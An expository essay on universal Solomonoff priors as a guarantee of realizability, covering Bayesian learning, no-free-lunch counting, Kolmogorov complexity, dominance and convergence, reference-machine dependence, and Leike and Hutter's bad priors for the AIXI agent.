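# Universal priors as a way to guarantee realizability, and what the guarantee costs

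## What realizability is and why a learner needs it

In statistics and machine learning, realizability means that the truth a learner is looking for is among the possibilities it considers. A spam filter that picks the best of a thousand rules can find the right rule only if it is one of the thousand. Many proofs in learning theory assume realizability, but in practice there is usually no way to check whether it holds.

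A universal prior is meant to guarantee realizability for all problems at once. The learner considers every rule that a computer could carry out and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The best-known example goes back to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence. If it works as its defenders hope, designers no longer have to worry that the right rule is missing from those the learner considers. To judge what this guarantee covers and what its drawbacks are, we first need to understand realizability.

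### Learning from labelled examples

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, starts with a newcomer to an island who has to find out which papayas taste good. She tries some, notes each one's colour, softness and label (tasty or not), and looks for a rule that predicts the label of the next one. Her hypothesis class is the set of rules she considers, for example every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two values and the softness between those two".

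A Bayesian learner also gives every hypothesis a weight before any data come in. These weights are the prior, and they add up to one. When a labelled example arrives, the learner multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the label, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one again. This is Bayes' rule:

P(h | data) = P(data | h) × P(h) / P(data)

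The new weights are the posterior. Hypotheses that predict well gain weight from the others. But a hypothesis outside the class starts with zero weight, and multiplication leaves it at zero however much evidence arrives.

In the textbook definition, a learning problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class has zero error. If papayas come at random from some source and a correct rule labels them, the error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a random papaya. Labels can also be partly random, since two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different. A Bayesian learner then needs some hypothesis with positive prior weight to assign the true probabilities. Designers often want the machine to learn a particular rule, called the intended concept. Realizability then means that the class contains that rule.

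### When the right hypothesis is missing

Suppose that 70 percent of the island's papayas are tasty, and that the learner now ignores colour and softness and estimates only that percentage. It considers two hypotheses, 50 percent and 90 percent, and starts with half its weight on each. After ten papayas, seven of them tasty, the weight on 50 percent has risen to about 67 percent. After a hundred, with seventy tasty, it is 99.9 percent. After a thousand, with seven hundred tasty, the odds in favour of 50 percent are about 10³¹ to one. The learner is then almost certain of a figure that is wrong by twenty points, and more data only make it more certain.

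If we add the true figure to the class with a prior weight of just 1 percent, and split the rest between the other two, the same hundred papayas raise its weight to 98.7 percent. The universal prior is attractive because a small weight on the truth is enough, as long as it isn't zero.

Both wrong hypotheses miss by twenty points, but the posterior strongly favors the 50 percent hypothesis because the 90 percent one gives a bad papaya a probability of only 10 percent, when thirty in a hundred are bad. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference in fit. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an observation and the probability that the hypothesis gives it, averaged over observations from the true source. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.08 for the 50 percent hypothesis and 0.15 for the 90 percent one. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional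 Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that if the observations are independent draws from one source outside the class, the posterior concentrates around the member with the smallest divergence from that source. The theorem also requires conditions on how much prior weight lies near that member and on how complex the class is.

How much harm this does depends on what the learner is for. Under conditions given by Kleijn and van der Vaart, a statistician who fits a curve and wrongly assumes bell-shaped errors can still recover the curve she wants, even though her class lacks the true source. But her stated confidence may be wrong. As *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains, when the model is wrong, a range to which the posterior assigns 95 percent probability can contain the right value with a frequency arbitrarily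 far from 95 percent, even when the data identify that value.

Agnostic learning is the setting for classes that may not contain the truth. The learner only has to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class. That guarantee may be enough for routine forecasting, but it is relative to the class. If the best hypothesis mislabels one papaya in five, a learner that mislabels slightly more than one in five still satisfies the guarantee.

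### A learner that asks when it is unsure

The relative guarantee is least useful to a learner whose safety depends on recognising when it doesn't know the answer. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the task of noticing when the training data leave the right answer open, and asking a person only in those cases. It calls this "inductive ambiguity identification", a term from an earlier MIRI agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (2014). Taylor and colleagues illustrate the task with an old parable about the US army, in which a neural network learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, and the network was sorting the pictures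 by brightness.

A better learner keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far. With these pictures, it would have kept two rules, one about tanks and one about brightness. It labels a new picture itself if the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a person for the label, though the exact rules for when to ask vary. The two rules disagree about a photograph of an American tank in bright sunshine, so a person supplies the label, which rules out the brightness rule.

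Suppose the class no longer contains the rule about tanks, only the brightness rule and one based on how sharp the shadows are. Both fit the training pictures perfectly, and both classify the American tank in the sun as Soviet. Because they agree, the learner does not ask, and it gives the wrong answer with no sign of doubt.

The tank learner is worse off than the papaya learner in one respect. The papaya learner kept receiving true labels, so someone who compared its forecasts with the record would have caught the discrepancy. The tank learner gets a label only when its hypotheses disagree, so it gets no correction when they agree on a wrong answer. They may disagree about some other picture, and the label a person then supplies may prove all of them wrong, which would reveal that something was missing. Nothing in the method ensures that this happens before a serious mistake. A designer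 could also have people check a random sample of the confident answers, and probably should, but spot checks find common errors and miss rare ones. Taylor and colleagues want a much stricter standard, in which the system makes no significant mistakes at all after a certain period.

They acknowledge that guarantees for learners of this kind hold only if one of the hypotheses in the set is correct, and that the known efficient methods cover only simple classes, such as small finite sets. They cite one variant that tolerates some failures of realizability, but the number of questions it asks the user can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a MIRI talk on the same agenda, Jessica Taylor counted the realizability assumption among the method's main problems because hypotheses must fit inside the learner,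 which is too small to contain the universe.

Taylor also described a softer condition. Let P be the prior that would have been right for the problem, and Q the one the learner actually has. Instead of asking for Q = P, ask only for a "grain of truth", meaning that for some fixed number k and every rule f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

She reported encouraging early results under this assumption for some classification tasks. It is much more forgiving than the original assumption, since the learner's weights may be too small by a factor of k. But the learner must still give some weight to every rule that the right prior gives any weight, so leaving such a rule out of the class violates both assumptions.

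### Why the class cannot simply contain everything

A class that contains every possible function from inputs to labels guarantees realizability, but a learner that uses it learns nothing about the labels of inputs it hasn't seen.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show this with a small problem. An unknown function f takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

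Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0. But consider

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

with arithmetic modulo 19, which means that only the remainder after division by 19 counts. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so this cubic fits the three observations as well as the straight line does. At x = 0 the product is −352, and adding 19 × 19 = 361 gives 9. One function answers 0 and the other answers 9, and the data have nothing to say about which is right.

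The three observations leave sixteen inputs free, each with nineteen possible values, so 19¹⁶ functions fit them, about 288 quintillion. Exactly one nineteenth of these functions give f(0) = 0, one nineteenth give f(0) = 1, and so on up to 18. A Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on every function therefore still assigns each answer a probability of 1/19, as it did before the observations. The same would be true after it had observed all eighteen other inputs, even though its class contains the true function.

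The counting works for any number of inputs and labels, and it gives the simplest of the no-free-lunch results. Among all the functions that fit what a learner has seen, every label at an unseen point is equally common, so no way of extrapolating is right for more of them than any other. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version for yes-or-no labels that applies to any learning method. If the learner sees fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is some problem that another rule would solve without error, but on which this learner has at least a one in seven chance of producing a rule that is wrong at least an eighth of the time. As in the 19-value example, the proof relies on the fact that labels on the inputs the learner has seen put no constraint on the labels of the rest. It follows that no learner can master the class of all functions on an infinite set of inputs.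 Hirata (2025) has published a machine-checked proof of the result in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

A smaller class escapes the theorem, and the arithmetic shows how. Suppose the problem is realizable and the class finite. A rule that errs more than a fraction ε of the time will get m independent examples all correct with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Multiply by the number of rules, |H|, to bound the chance that any bad rule survives. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

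m ≥ ln(|H| / δ) / ε

examples. The size of the class comes in only through its logarithm, so at a tolerated error of 1 percent, doubling the class costs about 70 more examples. That is cheap. But there are 2ᴺ yes-or-no rules on N inputs, and for the class of all of them the formula asks for some 70 examples per input, more than it would take to look at every input once.

So the learner has to favour some functions over others, but it is hard to say which. The small number of straight lines is not a good enough reason to favour them. The 19-value problem has only 361 (19 slopes times 19 intercepts), compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the cubic also belongs to a class of exactly 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. That class is contrived, but nothing in the formalism marks it as contrived or the straight lines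 as natural. A general preference for low degree does not help much either, because it does badly on a function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which anyone would call simple.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that we can't justify favouring straight lines by their past success, because learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem, and the same counting applies to it. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. A creature survives the day only if its function returns the day's input unchanged. Over three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, nearly all of them die. If the founding population was spread evenly over all functions, the survivors do no better than chance on day four, because selection cannot create a bias that the population lacked at the start.

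The theorems rule out a learner that does well without any preference, or one whose preference came entirely from data. They don't prove that a preference is a mistake, because they count all functions equally, and some functions may be more likely than others in our world.

Ebtekar and colleagues defend a preference for short programs. In ordinary programming languages, "return x" is shorter than the program for the cubic. The rounding function also has a short program, so this preference handles a case that a preference for low degree got wrong. The proposal is to put every computable hypothesis in the class and roughly halve a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. The class then contains the intended concept as long as some program computes it, and the weights are uneven enough to make learning possible. The learner will do badly on functions that have no short program,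 which are the great majority, so the proposal depends on the assumption that the functions we meet do have one.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes a consensus among Bayesian philosophers and machine-learning theorists that every prior and every learning method makes restrictive assumptions, which suit some circumstances and fail in others. He notes that advocates of Solomonoff's prior nonetheless promise a universal one, and that two of them have written that it "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction.

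## Writing down a universal prior and what it guarantees

Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe a conversation between Solomonoff and John McCarthy at the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference on artificial intelligence. McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem amounted to finding the input that makes a given machine print a desired output. Solomonoff suggested that predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning was an exception. McCarthy wondered whether a machine that printed the beginning and then carried on would give a reasonable guess, but they got no further. A universal prior applies McCarthy's idea to every machine and sets how much weight each machine's guess gets.

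Sequence prediction includes learning from labelled examples, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. In the papaya example, the sequence lists each papaya's colour and softness, then its label, and ends with the colour and softness of a new, unlabelled papaya. The next symbol is the new papaya's label. Computers can encode any symbols as zeros and ones, so a method that predicts the next bit is general enough.

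### Programs and their weights

Gács and Vitányi recount that Solomonoff, in a 1960 report, proposed a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ for a sequence whose shortest description has n bits. A description is a program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine, print the sequence. The reference machine is in effect a programming language. The number of bits in the shortest program is the description length, K, which most writers call Kolmogorov complexity after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached the same idea independently. K is small for a million ones, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses will almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of tosses itself.

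A hypothesis h also has a description length K(h), which is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities h gives to each sequence. The universal prior in its usual form gives h the weight 2^(−K(h)).

Prior weights must add up to at most one, but they don't if each ordinary program text of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so the weights for each length add up to one, and the total over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff's 1960 report avoided this with an ad hoc extra factor that shrank as the strings grew longer.

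The standard solution is a self-delimiting code, in which no program is the beginning of another. The machine can then tell from the program itself where it ends. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes one such code, which puts the length in front of the program and some ones in front of the length. Take the five-bit program 10110. In binary, five is 101, which has three digits. The coded program therefore starts with three ones and a zero, continues with 101, and ends with the program:

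111 0 101 10110

The machine counts the ones before the first zero to get the number of digits in the length, which is three here. Those three digits give the program's length as five bits, so the machine reads five more bits to get the program. The overhead is small for long programs, at only 41 extra bits for a program of a million bits.

The weights of such programs can't add up to more than one, a result known as Kraft's inequality. An n-bit program's weight, 2⁻ⁿ, is the chance that a series of fair coin tosses begins with that program. If no program is the beginning of another, the same tosses can't begin with two different programs, so these chances sum to at most one.

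### Adding up the programs that fit

A learner that relied on the single shortest program would ignore slightly longer ones that fit the data equally well, and there may be a great many of those. The modern formula counts them all. For a sequence x of bits already seen,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print a sequence beginning with x, and |p| is the length of p. To avoid counting anything twice, each p stops at the input bit that completes x. M(x) is then the probability that the machine's output begins with x when someone feeds it coin tosses.

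The prediction is a ratio of two such sums. If x1 stands for x followed by a 1, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is

M(x1) / M(x)

The lower sum includes programs that print x and then a 0, but the upper sum does not. Neither sum includes programs whose output does not start with x.

A toy machine with four hypotheses shows the arithmetic. "All ones" takes 3 bits and "alternate", which prints 1010 and so on, takes 4. "Four ones, then zeros" takes 9. "Fair coin" is a 5-bit program that copies the rest of its input to the output, so it needs four more bits of input to print 1111, nine in all. In units of 1/512, the sums come out as follows:

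| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Starting weight | Contribution to M(1111) | Contribution to M(11111) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 3 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Alternate | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 5 | 16 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four ones, then zeros | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 113 | 66 | 64.5 |

After 1111, the mixture assigns another 1 a probability of 64.5/66, or about 0.98. Two hypotheses fit the data perfectly but predict different next bits. The mixture's prediction is close to that of "all ones" because that hypothesis has a program six bits shorter, which gives it 64 times the weight of the other.

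If the next bit is a 0, "all ones" is ruled out. "Four ones, then zeros" has 1 of the remaining 1.5 units, so its share of the posterior rises from under 2 percent to two thirds, and the mixture gives a further 0 a probability of 5/6. The true percentage in the papaya example recovered from a small prior weight in the same way.

### What Levin made rigorous

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed four models of prediction. In one of them, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce it. He conceded in the abstract that he had few rigorous results and wasn't certain whether the first model was equivalent to the other three. Gács and Vitányi add that his early machines used markers to show where the input ended, which caused trouble with infinite sums.

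Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the mathematics around 1970. He wanted a natural framework for studying complexity and randomness, and was not trying to repair Solomonoff's paper, which he found hard to digest. The modern version of the theory uses a monotone machine, which reads its input bit by bit, writes output as it goes and never erases what it has written. The machine needs no end marker, and the sums converge.

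Levin also changed the hypothesis class. He did not use the computable measures, which would have been the obvious choice. A measure gives every finite sequence a probability. The empty sequence has probability one, and the probability of each sequence is split between its two continuations, so that P(x) = P(x0) + P(x1). A measure is computable if some program can calculate its values to any precision. As Sterkenburg notes in the 2026 chapter, one of Solomonoff's own models was a mixture over this class, and Solomonoff saw that the mixture was not computable.

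The underlying difficulty is that no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. Sterkenburg explains this with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list exactly the computable functions that return an answer for every input, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 is also computable and returns an answer for every input. But g differs from each fₙ at input n, so it is missing from the list.

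The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that give no answer for some inputs. When fₙ(n) has no value, g(n) has none either, so g can appear on the list. Programs for such functions are easy to list because every program counts, whether or not it finishes.

For sequences, the corresponding step is to admit programs that stop producing output. A program that prints 1111 and then runs forever without printing more gives 1111 a probability of one, but gives 11110 and 11111 a probability of zero, so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to less than the probability of 1111. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows this shortfall. It requires only that P(x) be at least P(x0) + P(x1), and that the empty sequence have a probability of at most one.

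Levin's class also relaxes computability. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that rise towards the correct value, but the program need not show how close they are. M has this property. We can estimate M(1111) by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight when its output reaches 1111. The estimate never goes down, but we don't know how close it is to M(1111), because a program that has printed nothing so far might still print 1111 later.

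Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, points out that relaxing computability requires moving to semimeasures. For a proper measure, the probabilities of all sequences of a given length sum to exactly one. Once the rising estimates for those sequences add up to 0.999, none of them can be more than 0.001 too low. A measure that a program can approximate from below is therefore fully computable, so relaxing computability for measures alone gives the same class of computable measures, which no program can list. For a semimeasure the total is unknown, so the same check is impossible.

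Unlike with the computable measures, a mixture of all the members of the widened class can itself be a member. But Sterkenburg observes that the plain mixture over computable measures is enough if the only aim is to converge on the truth for computable measures, and it also gives proper probabilities. Widening the class allows the mixture to be approximated from below, although its predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such sums. Solomonoff welcomed Levin's formalism but never liked the missing probability, and he kept arguing for rescaling the values into a true measure in a long technical dispute with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay.

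### Why random programs amount to a weighted average

The two descriptions so far are of the same predictor. In one, we run a universal machine on coin tosses and look at what it prints, and in the other, we give each hypothesis in a class a weight and average their predictions. "Fair coin" in the toy example shows how they connect. It contributed 1/512 to M(1111), which is both the weight of one nine-bit input and the weight of a five-bit hypothesis, 1/32, times the 1/16 chance that a fair coin gives four ones.

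The same split works in general. A universal machine first reads a self-delimiting code for some other monotone machine, then behaves like that machine on the rest of the input. If the input is random, the chance that it begins with the code for machine i is a fixed number w(i), equal to 2 to the minus the length of the code. After that, the remaining tosses serve as random input to machine i, which prints x with some probability νᵢ(x). Levin's theory shows that the semimeasures νᵢ obtainable this way are exactly the lower semicomputable ones. Therefore

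M(x) = Σ w(i) νᵢ(x)

and M is a universal mixture. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2013 that the equivalence also holds in the other direction. Every mixture over this class with suitably computable weights is the output distribution of some universal machine on random input.

Several codes may produce the same semimeasure. If the code is generated by random input, a hypothesis's weight is the sum of the weights of all its codes, while 2^(−K(h)) counts only the shortest. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* argues that the summed weights are preferable because they follow from random input and require fewer choices. The two priors can favour different hypotheses, but both give every hypothesis in the class a positive weight, which is all the guarantee requires.

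### Dominance and convergence

The guarantee comes from a property called dominance. For every hypothesis νᵢ in the class and every sequence x,

M(x) = Σ w(j) νⱼ(x) ≥ w(i) νᵢ(x)

The proof uses only the fact that a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them. In the toy example, if the true source is "four ones, then zeros", the mixture's probability for the data never falls below 1/512, however long the data get. If a learner considered only the fair coin, its probability for the data would halve with every bit and eventually fall below any positive limit.

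Suppose that the true source is deterministic. Whenever the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, its probability for the whole sequence at least halves. Dominance keeps that probability above a fixed positive bound, so mistakes of this size must eventually stop. Smaller errors must stop too, because if the mixture kept giving the correct bit a probability of only 99 percent, the sequence's probability would still shrink towards zero.

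For a random source, the argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of fit from the papaya example, because the mixture may give some observed bits a higher probability than the source does. Dominance keeps the divergence between the source and the mixture below a fixed bound, however many bits are predicted. This total is the sum of the expected divergences of the individual predictions, none of which is negative. Since the sum stays finite over infinitely many predictions, the expected errors must shrink toward zero.

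Solomonoff published the resulting consistency theorem in 1978. If a computable measure μ generates the data, then with probability one

M(b | x₁…xₜ) − μ(b | x₁…xₜ) → 0 as t grows

where b is the next bit and the notation stands for its probability given the first t bits. Gács and Vitányi illustrate the theorem with a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. On the odd positions the predictions approach one half. On the even ones they approach certainty about the right digit. Nobody has to tell the learner that the sequence has two parts or that one of them is π.

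"With probability one" allows for exceptions that together have probability zero. For example, a fair coin could come up 1 forever. The mixture would then assign higher and higher probability to the next 1, although the true probability is still one half. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an endless run of 1s has probability zero.

### In what sense this is realizability

The universal class contains every computable measure, each with a positive weight, so realizability holds whenever the true source is computable. Designers can know this without seeing any data or knowing which measure is the source. This is a much stronger guarantee than a statistician gets by assuming that a curve is straight or that errors are bell-shaped.

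Dominance also gives the weaker condition that Jessica Taylor described, in which the learner's weights may be too small by a factor of at most k. Suppose the right prior for a problem is some computable mixture P of computable hypotheses. P is itself a computable measure, so it belongs to the class, and M(x) ≥ w P(x) for some positive w. With k = 1/w, this is a grain-of-truth inequality, although it compares the probabilities of data, while Taylor's compared those of rules. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a theoretical paper largely from Google, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use "grain of truth" for the requirement that the class contain the true source. They stress that convergence then needs no assumption of independent observations or an unchanging environment. In this respect the universal mixture is far more general than the sample-size formula for finite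 classes and Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem on misspecified models, which both needed independent examples.

Even when the source is computable, the theorem covers only predictions of the next bit in the sequence that the learner actually sees. It does not guarantee that the learner will identify the true hypothesis, and two hypotheses that agree on everything observed can disagree about cases that never came up. The source also has to account for everything in the sequence. With labelled papayas, it includes the process that supplies the fruit, and the predictions converge to the labels that the taster will give, including the wrong ones. The intended concept may well have positive weight too, but the theorem gives no separate guarantee about it.

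### Whether simplicity does any of the work

Writers often present the convergence theorem as vindicating Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple explanations. The universal mixture gives more weight to short programs and provably converges on the truth, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

The proof does not support this, because it uses dominance, which needs only positive weights. As Gács and Vitányi remark, the result extends to any countable family of measures, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is the central point of Sterkenburg's 2016 paper. Because random programs and weighted mixtures are equivalent, "a predictor that prefers compressible sequences" can be redescribed as "a Bayesian predictor that assumes an effective source", where effective means lower semicomputable. The supposed vindication then reduces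 to the claim that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. That is true, but it would hold equally for any other countable assumption. In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that the coin tosses are not needed either. Other suitable random inputs to universal machines yield the same class of predictors, and with those inputs a program's probability no longer depends simply on its length.

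We can see this by reversing the weights in the toy example, so that the learner favors a complicated hypothesis. "Four ones, then zeros" gets the 3-bit weight, "fair coin" the 4-bit weight, "alternate" the 5-bit weight and "all ones" the 9-bit weight. After 1111, the probability of another 1 is 2/67, about 0.03, instead of 0.98. If the sequence is all ones, the fifth 1 eliminates "four ones, then zeros" and the probability of the next 1 rises to 0.75. After ten ones it is above 0.98, so the learner makes one bad prediction and then converges like the learner with the original weights.

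Rathmanner and Hutter make the best case for Occam's razor, and much of it concerns what happens before convergence. They reply to the no-free-lunch theorems that it is absurd to treat all possible data as equally likely. Someone who has seen only black ravens does not think the next one is as likely to be white or red as black. The world is highly structured, they argue, and every scientist relies on a bias towards simplicity to exploit that structure. Their prior combines this bias with a principle they take from Epicurus, which is to keep every explanation that is consistent with the evidence.

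Rathmanner and Hutter also argue that there is no neutral alternative. Equal weights are impossible on an infinite list of hypotheses, and even on a finite problem, "equal" is ambiguous. Suppose someone will draw 1,000 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and nobody knows the share of black balls. One could spread the prior equally over the possible numbers of black draws, from 0 to 1,000, or over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of draws. After four black balls, the first prior gives a fifth a probability of 5/6 and the second gives it one half. Both priors look impartial, but under the second, past draws never change the probability of the next one. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the universal prior approximately avoids depending on how the problem is described, and that any other reasonable prior gives error bounds that are about the same or weaker.

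This is a good argument for having some preference, and a reasonable one for preferring short programs. It does not contradict Sterkenburg, because a better bound on early errors is different from a guarantee of convergence. The practical value of the better bound depends on whether the source has a short program, which we can't determine mathematically. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves list a general bias towards structured environments among the assumptions they need.

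Part of the preference is unavoidable, though. If infinitely many weights sum to at most one, only finitely many can exceed any given positive level, so sufficiently long programs must all get very little weight. In that sense, any prior over all programs is biased against complexity. But this constraint applies only in the limit, so it allows any ordering among the first trillion programs, or among all the programs anyone will ever write.

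The claim to realizability therefore depends only on what the class contains, not on the preference for short programs. Sterkenburg doubts that computability makes sense as a restriction on nature, and finds it more natural as a restriction on the prediction methods people can devise. Dominance supports this reading because it holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. Under logarithmic loss, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant. The mixture would then do about as well as any method could, if people could actually use it.

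## Choosing a reference machine and a computable approximation

Anyone who uses the universal mixture must make two decisions that the theorems leave open. They must choose a reference machine from infinitely many universal machines, and description lengths depend on that choice. They must also choose a computable approximation, because the mixture is an infinite sum that no computer can finish calculating. Defenders of universal priors have a reply to each problem, but the two replies are hard to reconcile.

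### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U can imitate any machine, some string of bits makes U behave like V from then on. This string is in effect an interpreter for V's programming language. If it has c bits, we can turn any program for V into one for U by putting those c bits in front. So for every hypothesis h,

K_U(h) ≤ K_V(h) + c

and exchanging the two machines gives the same kind of bound in the other direction. This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the machines but not on h. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, spell out what this means for prediction. On a deterministic computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's description length, so a change of machine alters the limit on errors only by a constant.

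The constant can be large, though. An interpreter of one kilobyte has 8,000 bits, so two machines' weights for the same hypothesis can differ by a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. Sterkenburg adds that it matters whether we choose the machines or the data first. If we fix two machines and let a sequence grow, the two description lengths per bit of sequence converge, because c stays the same. But the two lengths can differ by any amount if we choose the machines after fixing the sequence.

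A universal machine can be built to give a particular string a short description. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary universal machine. Suppose a new machine prints that list if its input starts with a 0, and runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine if it starts with a 1. The new machine is also universal, and every old program is only one bit longer, but the list now has a description length of one bit.

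Another machine prevents learning for as long as we like. It reads m bits, runs the rest of its input on an ordinary universal machine, and flips the i-th bit of the output whenever the i-th of the m bits is 1. The machine is universal because putting m zeros in front of a program leaves its output unchanged. But on random input the m bits are coin tosses, so all possible values of the first m output bits are equally likely. The mixture for this machine therefore learns nothing from those bits, like the learner in the 19-value problem that gave every function equal weight. If m is a billion, the mixture still gives the next 1 a probability of one half after 999,999,999 ones in a row. The convergence theorem holds for this mixture, but it describes only what happens after the first billion bits.

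Nobody would choose such a machine on purpose, and the differences among ordinary programming languages are smaller. But the convergence theorem applies equally to all universal machines, so it gives no reason to prefer an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter note that researchers have tried to identify a natural machine and that no answer is in sight.

Averaging over all machines does not avoid the choice. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted average of the mixtures of all universal machines is itself the mixture of some universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

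### Universal priors that mislead an agent

A predictor eventually recovers from a bad reference machine because the data keep arriving whatever it predicts, but an agent may never recover because its actions determine which data it sees. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward under this mixture, giving less weight to distant rewards.

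The "dogmatic prior" in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" can make AIXI follow almost any rule, such as "never press the button". The construction uses an environment H that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent obeys the rule, and gives zero reward forever after the first violation. H belongs to the class as long as the rule is computable. The new prior gives H a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, with ε small. It is still a universal prior, since every hypothesis in the class has positive weight.

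While the agent obeys, H and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so the posterior weight of H stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure that pressing the button leads to zero reward forever. On a scale where the maximum reward at every step counts as 1, it values pressing the button at less than 0.01. It will obey as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying, even if the button would in fact bring the maximum reward forever.

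It follows that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI perform about as well as that policy in every environment. This also undermines an intelligence measure by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments using a universal prior. If we calculate the measure with a different universal prior, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum.

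Leike and Hutter also adapt the machine with m extra bits so that it reverses the agent's actions instead of the output. With this machine, every policy looks equally good if the agent cares only about its first m steps. They concede that the machine is unnatural, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and because the construction fails if the agent's lifetime is extended. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

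The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Under the dogmatic prior above, the agent would pick something other than H about once in a hundred draws, and might then press the button. This works where mistakes are reversible, but an agent that tries everything will also try actions it can't undo.

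A learner that asks people for labels, like the one in the tank example, has a milder version of the same problem, because its own decisions affect which labels it sees. The invariance theorem doesn't ensure that the choice of machine is harmless for such a learner.

### Measuring length relative to what is already known

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a predictor should compete with the methods accessible to its user, so they do not look for a neutral machine. They argue that accessibility depends on all the information the user already has, which they call the user's vantage point. For someone with only an alphabet, a description of *Hamlet* is as long as the play. Someone with decompression software needs only a compressed file, someone with internet access a short command, and someone who owns a copy just the title.

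To formalise this, they give the reference machine a second input containing a fixed string q, which holds everything the user knows or can look up. A program can then include the address of anything in q instead of the thing itself. Let M^q(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its first input is a sequence of coin tosses and its second is q. If q contains a Python interpreter, any hypothesis with a short Python program also has a short program on this machine. Any better-suited language the user has access to is already in q, which removes much of the dispute over languages.

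Their main theorem limits the regret of M^q against any rival predictor p on any data x. They measure loss in bits, as the logarithm of one over the probability that a predictor gave to the data. They also define the information that p's code contains about x, beyond what is already in q:

MI^q(p : x) = log M^(p,q)(x) − log M^q(x)

This is the number of bits by which the mixture's loss falls if it can consult the rival's code as well as q. The theorem is

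loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant

where the constant depends only on the reference machine. The proof is short. A mixture that can consult p's code does about as well as p, because one of its short programs simply runs p. If it can also consult q, its loss rises by at most a constant. So p cannot do much better than the mixture with access to both, and the gap between that mixture and M^q is MI^q(p : x) by definition.

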